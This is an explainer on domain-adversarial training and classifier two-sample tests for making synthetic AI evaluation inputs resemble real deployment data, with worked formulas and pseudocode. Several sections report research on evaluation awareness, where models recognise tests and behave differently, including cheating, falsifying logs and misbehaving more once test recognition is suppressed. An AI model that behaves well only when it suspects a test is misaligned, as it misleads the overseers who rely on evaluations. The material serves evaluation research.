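# Domain-adversarial training for making synthetic test inputs resemble deployment data

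## Why synthetic test inputs differ from real ones, and where adversarial training can act

Domain-adversarial training is a machine-learning method that makes a neural network represent data from two sources in similar ways. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* for cases where one source has plenty of labelled data and the other has none. For example, computer-generated images are plentiful and already labelled, but a network trained on them may do badly on photographs. The method trains the network against a classifier that learns to tell which source an image came from, until the classifier does little better than guessing.

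A similar mismatch affects tests of AI systems. Developers and outside evaluators often invent their test inputs, and real users write differently. Little published research applies domain-adversarial training directly to tests of AI systems, so much of the evidence comes from older research on adapting models from one data source to another and newer research on models that recognise when they are being tested.

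### Test sets, domains and features

Before releasing a support chatbot, a furniture shop's staff might write 1,000 customer messages, run the chatbot on each one, and count how often it promises a refund that the shop's terms do not allow. These messages are the evaluation set, and the chatbot is the tested model. Each message is a synthetic input, meaning that someone wrote or generated it for the test. The messages that customers send after release are deployment data, or real inputs.

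A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, which gives a probability to every input the source can produce. The staff tend to write one clear request per message and include the order number. Customers paste in half a delivery email, complain about two orders at once, or send "still nothing??" at midnight. Either group could write either kind of message, but the proportions differ, so synthetic and real inputs are two domains.

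A neural network turns a message into numbers, layer by layer, and uses these numbers, called features, to make its later decisions. One feature might increase with the politeness of the message, though most have no such simple interpretation. A domain classifier is a model that sorts inputs into two classes, synthetic and real.

Such models learn by gradient descent. A loss measures how wrong the model's answers are on a batch of examples. The gradient is how fast the loss would grow as each of the model's adjustable weights grew. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A domain classifier trained this way on the shop's data might learn to use order numbers, complete sentences and the absence of typing errors as clues, without anyone having listed them.

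### Why evaluators invent inputs

Privacy is one reason synthetic test inputs differ from real ones. Companies usually cannot share their users' conversations with academics or independent safety organisations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a blog post on outside evaluation, so the most informative evidence stays with the laboratory that built the model. Access is limited even inside a laboratory. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but they used only traffic from people who allow their data to be used to improve models, removed identifying information first, and left out business accounts and temporary chats.

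A new product also has no traffic before its release. The furniture shop could use old customer emails to its staff, but people may write differently to a chatbot.

Synthetic inputs also let evaluators test for failures without waiting for them to happen in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes some failures that are too rare to turn up in routine traffic and others that are too serious to risk in deployment. A customer who tries to talk the chatbot into revealing a neighbour's address may come along once in a hundred thousand conversations, but an evaluator can write fifty such attempts in an afternoon. The resulting set is deliberately unrepresentative, which is fine for a stress test but misleading if someone treats the result as a forecast of the chatbot's behaviour in deployment.

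### Wrong estimates of failure rates

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the chatbot makes a forbidden promise when it receives message $x$. The test measures the average of $f$ over synthetic messages, while the shop wants the average over real ones. The difference is the behavioural gap:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{synthetic}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{real}}}[f(x)].$$

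Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot fails on 1% of tidy messages and 6% of untidy ones. If 90% of the staff's test messages are tidy, the measured failure rate is 1.5%. If only 30% of customers' messages are tidy, the failure rate after release is 4.5%, three times as high. This difference comes entirely from the proportions of tidy and untidy messages, so it can arise even if every test message is believable.

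Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations, which consist of real prompts that had earlier led a model to misbehave, would have predicted whether rates of misbehaviour rose or fell from one release to the next. Among cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the evaluations got the direction right in 7 of 13, which is about chance. Because the prompts came from real users, this result is evidence about the effect of selecting prompts, not the effect of artificial wording. Williams and colleagues expected handwritten or synthetic prompts to predict about as well, but did not test this.

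### Tests that the model recognises

A mismatch can also do harm if the tested model detects it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not its output mentions it. If the chatbot is stricter about refunds whenever a message looks like a test, the staff's tests will overstate how strict it is with customers. In the formula this is still a difference between two averages of $f$, but it needs a different remedy. The shop can correct for having too few untidy messages by giving the ones it has more weight, but it can't correct this way for a clue that every synthetic message carries.

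In an early systematic measurement, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluations or real use. Because the wording of the question matters, the study started with 28 candidate questions and kept five, based on their performance and cost on one model, GPT-4.1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's results as an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn test transcript receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly drawn real one, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

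Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, new transcripts and questions tailored to each model. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest within that family. They also found that the usual set-up is flawed because scores vary with which model wrote the replies. In real transcripts, this explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and every judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. Some of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests may therefore be a response to a familiar or unfamiliar writing style.

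A model that can pick out tests when asked may also not notice them unasked, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. Counting a model's spontaneous mentions of being tested can instead understate its awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) relays figures from the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after the interaction, the share of evaluations that the model identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

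### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition would be harmless if models then carried on as usual. The evidence that they do not is real but uneven.

The most direct evidence comes from interventions inside a model. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, many of them connected with fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. Its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising them.

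In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced where such reasoning comes from by following the o3 model through a stage of capability training that included no safety tasks. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while misbehaviour stayed high or increased in many of the test environments. In one environment, which tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not say whether the model had learnt to behave or had learnt to stop stating its reasons. The reasoning is rare in real use. They confirmed it in roughly 0.03% of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, but those replies came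 from a different model, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

Results on openly available models conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff planted remarks about testing in the models' reasoning and found little effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks are associated with safer behaviour across models, and that they cause more refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on the FORTRESS safety benchmark.

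It is also not settled whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, studied agents on long tasks that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared test cases with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one would expect suspicion of a test to improve their behavior. The gap was largest in the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for. In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. OpenAI notes that the tests kept some value, since models that scored better on them also tended to do better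 in real use.

An implausible situation, such as a warning placed where no ordinary workplace would put one, may reveal that an input is synthetic more than polished prose does. Adding spelling mistakes to the furniture shop's messages would not remove that kind of clue.

The newest system cards, which report developers' tests of a model at release, show recognition of tests still rising. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal evidence that the model took the situation for a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card offers little on how far the behaviour moved or in which direction. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra,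 according to thezvi's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A small experiment from November 2026 hints that the newest models may also react to simply being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment built to tempt a model into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while for the preceding Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result contrasts with Hsu and Arnesen's null result, but it rests on a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

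### Where adversarial pressure can act

An evaluator can use training against a domain classifier to change the features of an auxiliary network, the inputs themselves, or the tested model.

The original method changes only the features. Ganin and colleagues train a network with three parts. The first computes features from the input, the second predicts the label of interest from those features, and the third, the domain classifier, predicts the source from the same features. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradient passed back from the domain classifier, so training favours features that make the source hard to predict. Ganin and colleagues contrast this with earlier approaches that reweight the examples or apply a geometric transformation to a fixed set of features.

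Domain-adversarial training changes how the auxiliary network represents messages but leaves their text unchanged. After training, the network may compute nearly the same features for the staff's "Order 48213 has not arrived, please advise" and a customer's "still nothing??". The chatbot receives the text, not these features, and computes its own, in which the two messages may be as far apart as before. Aligned features can therefore help the shop decide which test messages to keep or how much weight to give each, but they do not make any message harder to recognise as a test.

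Adversarial training can change the messages only if it is applied to a generator, a model that writes or rewrites synthetic inputs. Ganin and colleagues note that their method resembles the generative adversarial networks of Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), which measure and reduce the difference between real and generated samples in much the same way. A generator for the shop would draft customer messages, a domain classifier would try to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator would adjust until the classifier failed. This is harder with text than with images because a generator picks one word at a time, and a gradient does not pass through such a choice as smoothly as it passes through the brightness of a pixel. A common workaround is to use the classifier's output as a reward for the generator. A generator that closely matches real traffic will also almost never produce a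 customer who is trying to get a neighbour's address, and cases like that were among the reasons for inventing inputs. The shop would have to fix the content of such messages and let adversarial training change only the rest.

Adversarial training can also change the tested model, so that its own features carry less information about whether an input belongs to a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) does this in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* and calls it regime-blind fine-tuning. The test messages are unchanged, so a new classifier could still tell them from real ones. The shop's test results then describe the altered chatbot, so that is the version it would have to release.

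## The domain classifier: measuring how separable synthetic and real inputs are

Adversarial training needs a domain classifier to train against, whether the training changes features, messages or the tested model. The same kind of classifier can also be used alone to measure how separable synthetic and real inputs are. If it sorts new inputs into synthetic and real with 95% accuracy, the test set differs from deployment data in a way that a model can learn from examples. If it does no better than chance, either the two kinds of input are alike or the classifier is too weak to find the difference.

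### Training and scoring the classifier

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure in five steps. The furniture shop would first collect equal numbers of messages from each domain, say 1,000 from staff and 1,000 from customers, and label them by source. It would then shuffle the messages and split them into training and held-out parts, train the classifier on the training part, and count how many held-out messages it labels correctly. Finally, the shop would compute how likely that accuracy would be if the staff and customer messages came from the same distribution, in which case accuracy should be near 50%.

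Equal numbers matter because a classifier can otherwise get high accuracy by always choosing the larger class. With 9,000 customer messages and 1,000 staff messages, labelling everything "real" gives 90% accuracy. The shop can discard the surplus customer messages, or it can calculate accuracy separately for each class and average the two figures, which is known as balanced accuracy. *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) uses balanced accuracy because the class proportions then cancel out.

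Lopez-Paz and Oquab split their data at random, which is appropriate when examples are independent, but messages often are not. If five employees wrote the test messages and one always signs off with "Kind regards, Jo", a random split puts some of Jo's messages in both parts, and the classifier can raise its accuracy by memorizing Jo's habits. The shop should therefore keep all messages by the same person, whether employee or customer, on one side of the split. For generated messages, it should keep together everything that came from the same prompt template or scenario. With only five employees, the shop can hold out each in turn and average the results.

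### From accuracy to distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A \left| P_{\text{synthetic}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A) \right|.$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. In the earlier example, 90% of staff messages and 30% of customer messages were tidy. If tidiness were the only difference, the event "the message is tidy" would differ most in probability between the two groups, and the distance would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

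The link to accuracy takes two lines of algebra. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a classifier labels synthetic. On balanced data, half the inputs are synthetic and half are real, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{synthetic}}(A) + \tfrac12\left(1 - P_{\text{real}}(A)\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(P_{\text{synthetic}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A)\right).$$

The best classifier uses the $A$ that maximizes the last bracket, and that maximum is the total variation distance. The best possible accuracy is therefore $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. In the shop's case, the classifier reaches this maximum of 80% by labeling every tidy message synthetic, which correctly classifies 90% of the staff's messages and 70% of the customers'.

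Ganin and colleagues use a related measure, the proxy A-distance, which they take from work by Ben-David and colleagues (2006). If $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate on held-out data, then

$$\hat d_{\mathcal A} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

The measure is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 2 for one that never errs. For the shop, an error rate of 20% gives 1.2, which is twice the total variation distance, a relation that holds only for the best possible classifier. The proxy A-distance approximates a quantity that compares the two distributions only on events that a chosen family of classifiers can pick out, so a narrow family may miss the event on which the distributions differ most. Ganin and colleagues estimate this quantity with either a linear classifier or a small neural network, so their figures depend partly on that choice.

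Any real classifier does at most as well as the best one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} \geq 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves this inequality for balanced classes. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the same relation to audit synthetic data, and shows that the bound falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, which is its error minus that of the best possible classifier. The excess error is unknown when the only evidence is two sets of messages.

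### Why a classifier's failure proves little

Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, demonstrated the problem on two simple distributions whose densities they knew, so they could calculate the best possible accuracy, which was 65%. A neural network trained on too few samples reached only about 50%, as did one with too few internal units. Either result would have suggested that the distributions were the same. Bischoff and colleagues point out that this makes the test easy to misuse, because anyone who wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into the classifier.

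Strong classifiers often reach high accuracy even when synthetic and real inputs differ only slightly. Bischoff and colleagues shifted every dimension of a distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to see in any one dimension. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, the best possible accuracy is 55% with one dimension but 89% with a hundred, because the small differences add up. They also fitted two simple models to images of handwritten 1s. One model's images looked clearly better than the other's, yet a classifier separated both from the real images perfectly.

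*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports similar results for modern image generators with good scores on a standard quality measure. Most of the classifiers distinguished generated from real images with over 98% accuracy, and accuracy rose with the number of training images, passing 99.5% at 50,000 per source. These results are for images, but small differences can also accumulate over a long conversation, so a synthetic conversation may convince a reader and still be easy for a trained network to identify.

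An accuracy near 50% is therefore worth reporting only with evidence that the classifier could have found a difference. The shop could train several kinds of classifier on growing amounts of data and see whether accuracy is still rising. It could also plant a known difference, for instance by removing the final full stop from a tenth of the staff's messages, and check whether the classifier can tell that set from an untouched set of staff messages. A classifier that misses the planted difference would probably miss natural ones of the same size.

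### How many held-out inputs the measurement needs

Even a good classifier's accuracy is uncertain when the held-out set is small. With $n$ independent held-out inputs and a true accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval extends about $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25/n}$ on either side of the measured value. If the shop holds out 400 messages, this margin is 4.9 percentage points. A measured accuracy of exactly 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of almost 55%, and so with a total variation distance of about 0.1.

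To distinguish 50.5% from 50%, the shop might ask for an interval of half a point on either side:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.005^2} \approx 38{,}400.$$

Half of these inputs would be synthetic and half real, not counting the messages used for training. Half a percentage point of accuracy corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.01, which may matter if the behaviour of interest occurs on only about 1% of inputs.

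Even with 38,400 inputs, a classifier with a true accuracy of 50.5% would produce a significant result at the 5% level only about 62% of the time, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 61,800 held-out inputs. Larger differences require far fewer, and for a true accuracy of 55%, about 620 are enough for an 80% chance.

These calculations assume independent inputs. Suppose each source of messages, staff or customer, contributes ten, and the classifier's successes within a source have a correlation of 0.1. The shop would then need almost twice as many messages for the same precision. A generator can easily supply the synthetic half, so a small company is limited by how many different customers it has. Adding held-out messages also only makes the estimate of this classifier's accuracy more precise, and a better classifier might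 still find a larger difference.

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) builds sampling error into the bound. It adds the accuracy on synthetic inputs to the accuracy on real ones, subtracts 1, and then subtracts an allowance for chance that shrinks as the samples grow. The true distance exceeds the result with a chosen level of confidence. According to the paper, the usual cutoff, which labels an input synthetic when its estimated probability of being synthetic is above one half, can give a much weaker bound than another cutoff would.

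### Shortcuts

High accuracy can also mislead. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained image generators for different lengths of time and with networks of different sizes, then tried to rank them by how well a classifier could separate their output from photographs. Accuracy was nearly perfect for all of them, however good the images looked, because every generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab replaced the pixels with features extracted by a network already trained on natural images, the test could distinguish better generators from worse ones.

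Text can also contain artifacts that let the classifier tell synthetic from real inputs, and they often come from the way someone collected the data. Customer messages may carry a timestamp from the shop's database, while staff messages come from a spreadsheet. One export may keep line breaks and emoji that the other strips. The right fix depends on whether the chatbot receives the clue. If a timestamp exists only in the log, the shop should delete it before training the classifier. But if the chatbot's instructions contain the current date and every test runs with the same date, the shop should correct the tests, because hiding the date from the classifier would leave them unrealistic.

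Length is another common shortcut. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked a language model to pick one test transcript out of many real chats, and it remarked that the test was much longer than the rest. They suspected that the model was choosing the odd one out, and doubted that it saw length as a sign of testing. The shop can compare only messages of similar length, or cut both sets to the same length. Cutting can remove important content, so someone has to check what was cut.

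Topics also differ. For example, staff may write mostly about refunds, while customers mostly ask where their order is. The evaluation framework in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) controls for this by summarising the task in each real dialogue and instructing a simulated user to pursue the same task with a chatbot. Any remaining difference is then in how the user pursues the task. But the wrong mix of topics can also distort the measured failure rate, so the shop should run the classifier both with and without this matching.

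In whole conversations, the assistant's replies can also reveal the source, especially if one model answered the customers and a newer one answered the staff. Li and colleagues found that ratings of how real a transcript looks vary with the model that wrote the replies. The simplest control is to remove the assistant's turns. In one comparison of chats, Kissane and colleagues went further and showed only the user's first message, since later messages react to the assistant's replies.

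A quick check on any shortcut is to train a second classifier on that clue alone. If message length by itself gives 75% accuracy and a large network given the whole text gets 78%, most of the measured separability may come from length.

### Lists of named differences

An accuracy of 90% shows that the test messages need work but not what to change. To learn more from the classifier, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples it labels most confidently and the features it relies on most. Another approach is to choose in advance which properties matter and compare the two domains on each.

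In *Mirage*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2026) do this for phone calls between customers and contact-centre agents. They use 17 metrics in four groups: emotion and sentiment, linguistic complexity, interaction style, and conversational properties such as hesitation and repetition. They have a language model assign each turn, or each whole transcript, to a category on every metric, then compare how often each category occurs in real and synthetic transcripts. They also checked the model's labels against those of two human annotators on 972 items and found substantial agreement on all the metrics.

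The preprint, *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (2025), gives the sizes of the differences across several generation methods and four languages.

| Property | Real transcripts | Synthetic transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with interactional disfluency (hesitations, false starts and the like) | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
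| Transcripts with excellent coherence | 50–60% | nearly 90% |

The synthetic callers and agents were too fluent, too formal and too cheerful. The synthetic agents also offered solutions or explained procedures in most of their turns, whereas about 40% of real agents' turns offered no solution. The density of technical terms was one of the few properties that most methods got roughly right. Stronger generating models improved some language metrics but not the hesitations, transcription errors or style of interaction.

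The differences had practical consequences. Devanathan and colleagues tuned prompts on real or synthetic transcripts to perform quality checks, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's name. Prompts tuned on real transcripts scored 0.664 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 0.598 for the best synthetic method.

A list like this gives the shop specific things to fix, but it covers only the properties that someone thought of. Two sets of messages could match on all 17 metrics and still differ in how the properties combine. For example, real customers might be informal mainly when they are angry, while synthetic ones are informal at random. A trained classifier can find such combinations. Statistical significance is a poor guide to which items on the list matter, because with thousands of turns even tiny differences become significant. In English, one method's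 mix of question types differed from the real mix with a p-value that rounds to zero, but the divergence was only 0.003 on a scale where hesitation often scored at least 20 times as much.

### Trained networks, linear probes and language-model judges

A network trained on the messages themselves comes closest to measuring the total variation distance, because it can use any difference in the text, but it needs the most data. If the shop has used one classifier to train a generator, it should not reuse that classifier to judge the result. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that a classifier trained alongside a generator may have adapted to that generator's quirks. They recommend training a classifier from scratch on inputs that neither the generator nor the first classifier has seen.

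A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the tested chatbot's features, also called activations, at one layer and labels the input synthetic if the sum exceeds a threshold. It cannot find a difference that the messages lack, because the chatbot computes its features from the messages. A successful probe shows that information about the source is available inside the chatbot, but not that it affects the chatbot's replies. A probe can fail even when the messages differ, because the layer may have lost the difference or may carry it in a form that a weighted sum misses. Another layer may still carry it. Probes also require access to the chatbot's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

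A language-model judge needs no training, so an evaluator can start with a few dozen transcripts, showing the judge each one and asking whether it is real. However, the judge's prior expectations can bias its answers. *OSynth* (2026), a study of synthetic meeting transcripts, showed GPT-5.4 a mix of 50 real and 50 synthetic transcripts, one at a time. The model was right 59% of the time, which looks close to guessing, but it called 91 of the 100 transcripts real. It therefore identified all 50 real transcripts but only 9 of the synthetic ones.

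The two accuracies, 100% and 18%, imply a total variation distance of at least 0.18 before allowing for chance. The correction from *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* lowers this bound to about 0.09, although its approximation is rough for samples this small. All nine transcripts that the judge called synthetic were synthetic, so it could recognise at least some of them, and it might have caught more with a stricter standard for "real". *OSynth* treats the result only as supporting evidence of realism, because the judge leaned strongly towards "real". Anyone who uses a judge this way should report both accuracies, since this leaning doesn't show in the overall figure.

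### The realism win rate

A judge that must compare two transcripts can't call everything real. Kissane and colleagues pair a test transcript with each transcript in a set of real ones, tell the judge that each pair contains one test and one real transcript, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. A win rate of 50% means that this judge cannot tell the two apart, while 5% means that it identifies the test 95% of the time.

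Their test transcripts came from Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, giving the auditor real code and instructions raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in one group of coding tests. Kissane and colleagues preferred win rates to the judge's realism scores from 0 to 10, partly because the scores clustered around a few values and the judge sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

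A win rate comes from a judge that compares two transcripts, which gives it more information than a classifier that sees one input at a time. The best possible accuracy on pairs is therefore at least as high as on single inputs, so putting a win rate into the formula for total variation distance or the proxy A-distance can overstate the distance.

The choice of real transcripts also has a large effect on the score. Kissane and colleagues used one set of 25 sessions from the first author's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a mixed set of 10 Claude Code sessions and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users. Half of the WildChat conversations were harmful requests, and half came from users in unusual or vulnerable situations. When they paired these real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated the harmful chats as the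 least realistic, and Gemini 3 Pro showed a weaker form of the same bias. A perfectly realistic test of a harmful request could therefore score well below 50% against ordinary coding sessions.

The order of the two transcripts also affects the judge's choice. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon compared ten Petri transcripts, five about resisting shutdown and five about scheming, with ten WildChat conversations. Both judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the test transcript from first to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but accepted it as genuine research work when it came second.

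Averaging over both orders does not completely solve the problem. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce an average win rate of 50%, the same as for perfectly realistic tests. If a test transcript wins 20% of its pairs when shown first and 60% when shown second, its average is 40%, but the verdict depends on the order for at least two-fifths of the pairs.

Menon also asked the same judges to score each transcript separately. Every real transcript scored higher on average than every synthetic one, so the scores implied a 0% win rate for the synthetic transcripts. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, Opus 4.5 ranked the synthetic one higher in 4.4% to 7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28% to 45%, averaged over both orders. Sonnet 4.5 could evidently separate the transcripts much better than it did in the pairwise comparisons. A classifier's success is stronger evidence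 than its failure, so the separate scores deserve more weight. But they may partly reflect length, because the real transcripts were shorter than the synthetic ones even after Menon cut the longest synthetic ones. The study is also small, and both judges came from Anthropic.

The win rate is still useful for comparing versions of a test set, as long as the judge, the prompt and the real transcripts stay the same and each pair appears in both orders. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) offers some support for this use. The study tried two ways of making coding tests more realistic, separately and together, and then swapped the judges, so that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each judged the transcripts the other had judged before. The win rates and the ranking of the two methods changed, but both methods still improved on the baseline and the combination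 still came first. Large improvements may therefore hold under a different judge even when small ones do not.

Comparing synthetic inputs with similar real ones also helps. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its tests from real sessions and lets a simulated user continue them. Its comparison set includes 10 sessions with misbehaviour among 30, so that the judge can't identify a test by misbehaviour alone. The main measure is the difference between a continued session's win rate and that of the real session it started from. If the real session already looks odd to the judge, both rates should be low, and the difference reflects what the continuation added.

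## Gradient reversal: training features that the classifier cannot separate

The furniture shop's staff wrote the 1,000 test messages, so they know what each one is for. Suppose they label a message positive if it asks for a refund that the shop's terms do not allow, and negative otherwise. The shop wants an auxiliary network that also finds positive messages among its customers' messages, for example to count them or compare them with the staff's versions. But nobody has labelled the customers' messages, and a network trained only on the staff's messages may rely on clues that don't work on the customers' messages. If staff always write that an item is "outside the return window" and customers never do, the network may miss most of the real cases.

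Gradient reversal, the method of Ganin and colleagues, uses the unlabelled real inputs to steer the network away from such clues.

### The bound behind the method

The idea comes from a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 and that Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, restate term by term. Let $\mathcal H$ be a family of predictors, such as all networks of a certain shape. For every predictor $h$ in the family,

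$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{real}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{synthetic}}(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \gamma .$$

The shop can measure the error on synthetic messages because it has their labels. The probability that two predictors from the family disagree about a message can differ between the two domains, and the divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of predictors. Half the divergence is therefore at most the total variation distance, and the shop can estimate the divergence without labels. The last term, $\gamma$, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single predictor in the family can achieve. The shop cannot calculate it because it depends on the real labels.

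To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the predictor that achieves $\gamma$. On real messages, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ higher on real messages than on synthetic ones. On synthetic messages, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

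Suppose the network errs on 2% of staff messages and the divergence term is 0.6, the distance in the earlier example of tidy and untidy messages. The bound then allows an error of 62% plus $\gamma$ on customer messages, which is too loose to be useful. If the network could compute features on which the divergence term was only 0.04, the bound would fall to 6% plus $\gamma$. The method tries to learn such features. However, $\gamma$ also depends on the features, and nothing in the method keeps it small. Wang and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes it is small.

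### The objective

The network has a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$ and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$. Ganin and colleagues combine two losses in one objective:

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

The task loss is the average negative log probability that the label predictor assigns to the correct label, taken over labelled synthetic messages. The domain loss is the average negative log probability that the domain classifier assigns to the correct domain, computed separately for synthetic and real messages and then summed. The number $\lambda$ weights the domain loss.

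Training aims for a saddle point of $E$, where no change to the domain classifier alone can raise $E$ and no change to the feature extractor and label predictor can lower it. Because $E$ subtracts the domain loss, raising $E$ through $\theta_d$ lowers that loss, so the domain classifier learns to separate the domains as well as it can. The feature extractor must keep the task loss low while making the domain loss high.

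A domain classifier that can do no better than guess gives each message a probability of one half, so its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ per message. In *Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias*, Clavijo, Glaysher and colleagues (2020) adapted a network from one simulation of particle collisions to another. Their domain loss reached this value within the first few passes through the data and stayed there for most of the training.

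A feature extractor could reach the same value by computing identical features for every message, but then the label predictor could not distinguish messages with different labels. The task loss rules this out on synthetic messages but does not directly constrain the features of real ones.

### Reversing the gradient

Standard training software lowers a single loss for all weights at once, but here the feature extractor must raise the domain loss while the domain classifier lowers it. Ganin and colleagues solve this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the two. When the network processes a message, the layer passes the features on unchanged. During backpropagation, it flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before passing it to the feature extractor. In the original paper, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and $\lambda$ appears in the loss. Later descriptions usually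 have the layer multiply by $-\lambda$ instead, so that $\lambda$ doesn't scale the domain classifier's own updates.

```
for each training step:
    p      = step / total_steps
    lam    = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1
    S, y   = batch of synthetic messages and their labels
    R      = batch of real messages, same size, no labels

    fS, fR = extract(S), extract(R)
    task   = log_loss(predict_label(fS), y)
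    domain = log_loss(classify_domain(reverse(fS, lam)), "synthetic")
           + log_loss(classify_domain(reverse(fR, lam)), "real")

    take one gradient step that lowers (task + domain)

reverse(f, lam):
    forward pass:   output f
    backward pass:  output -lam * (gradient received)
```

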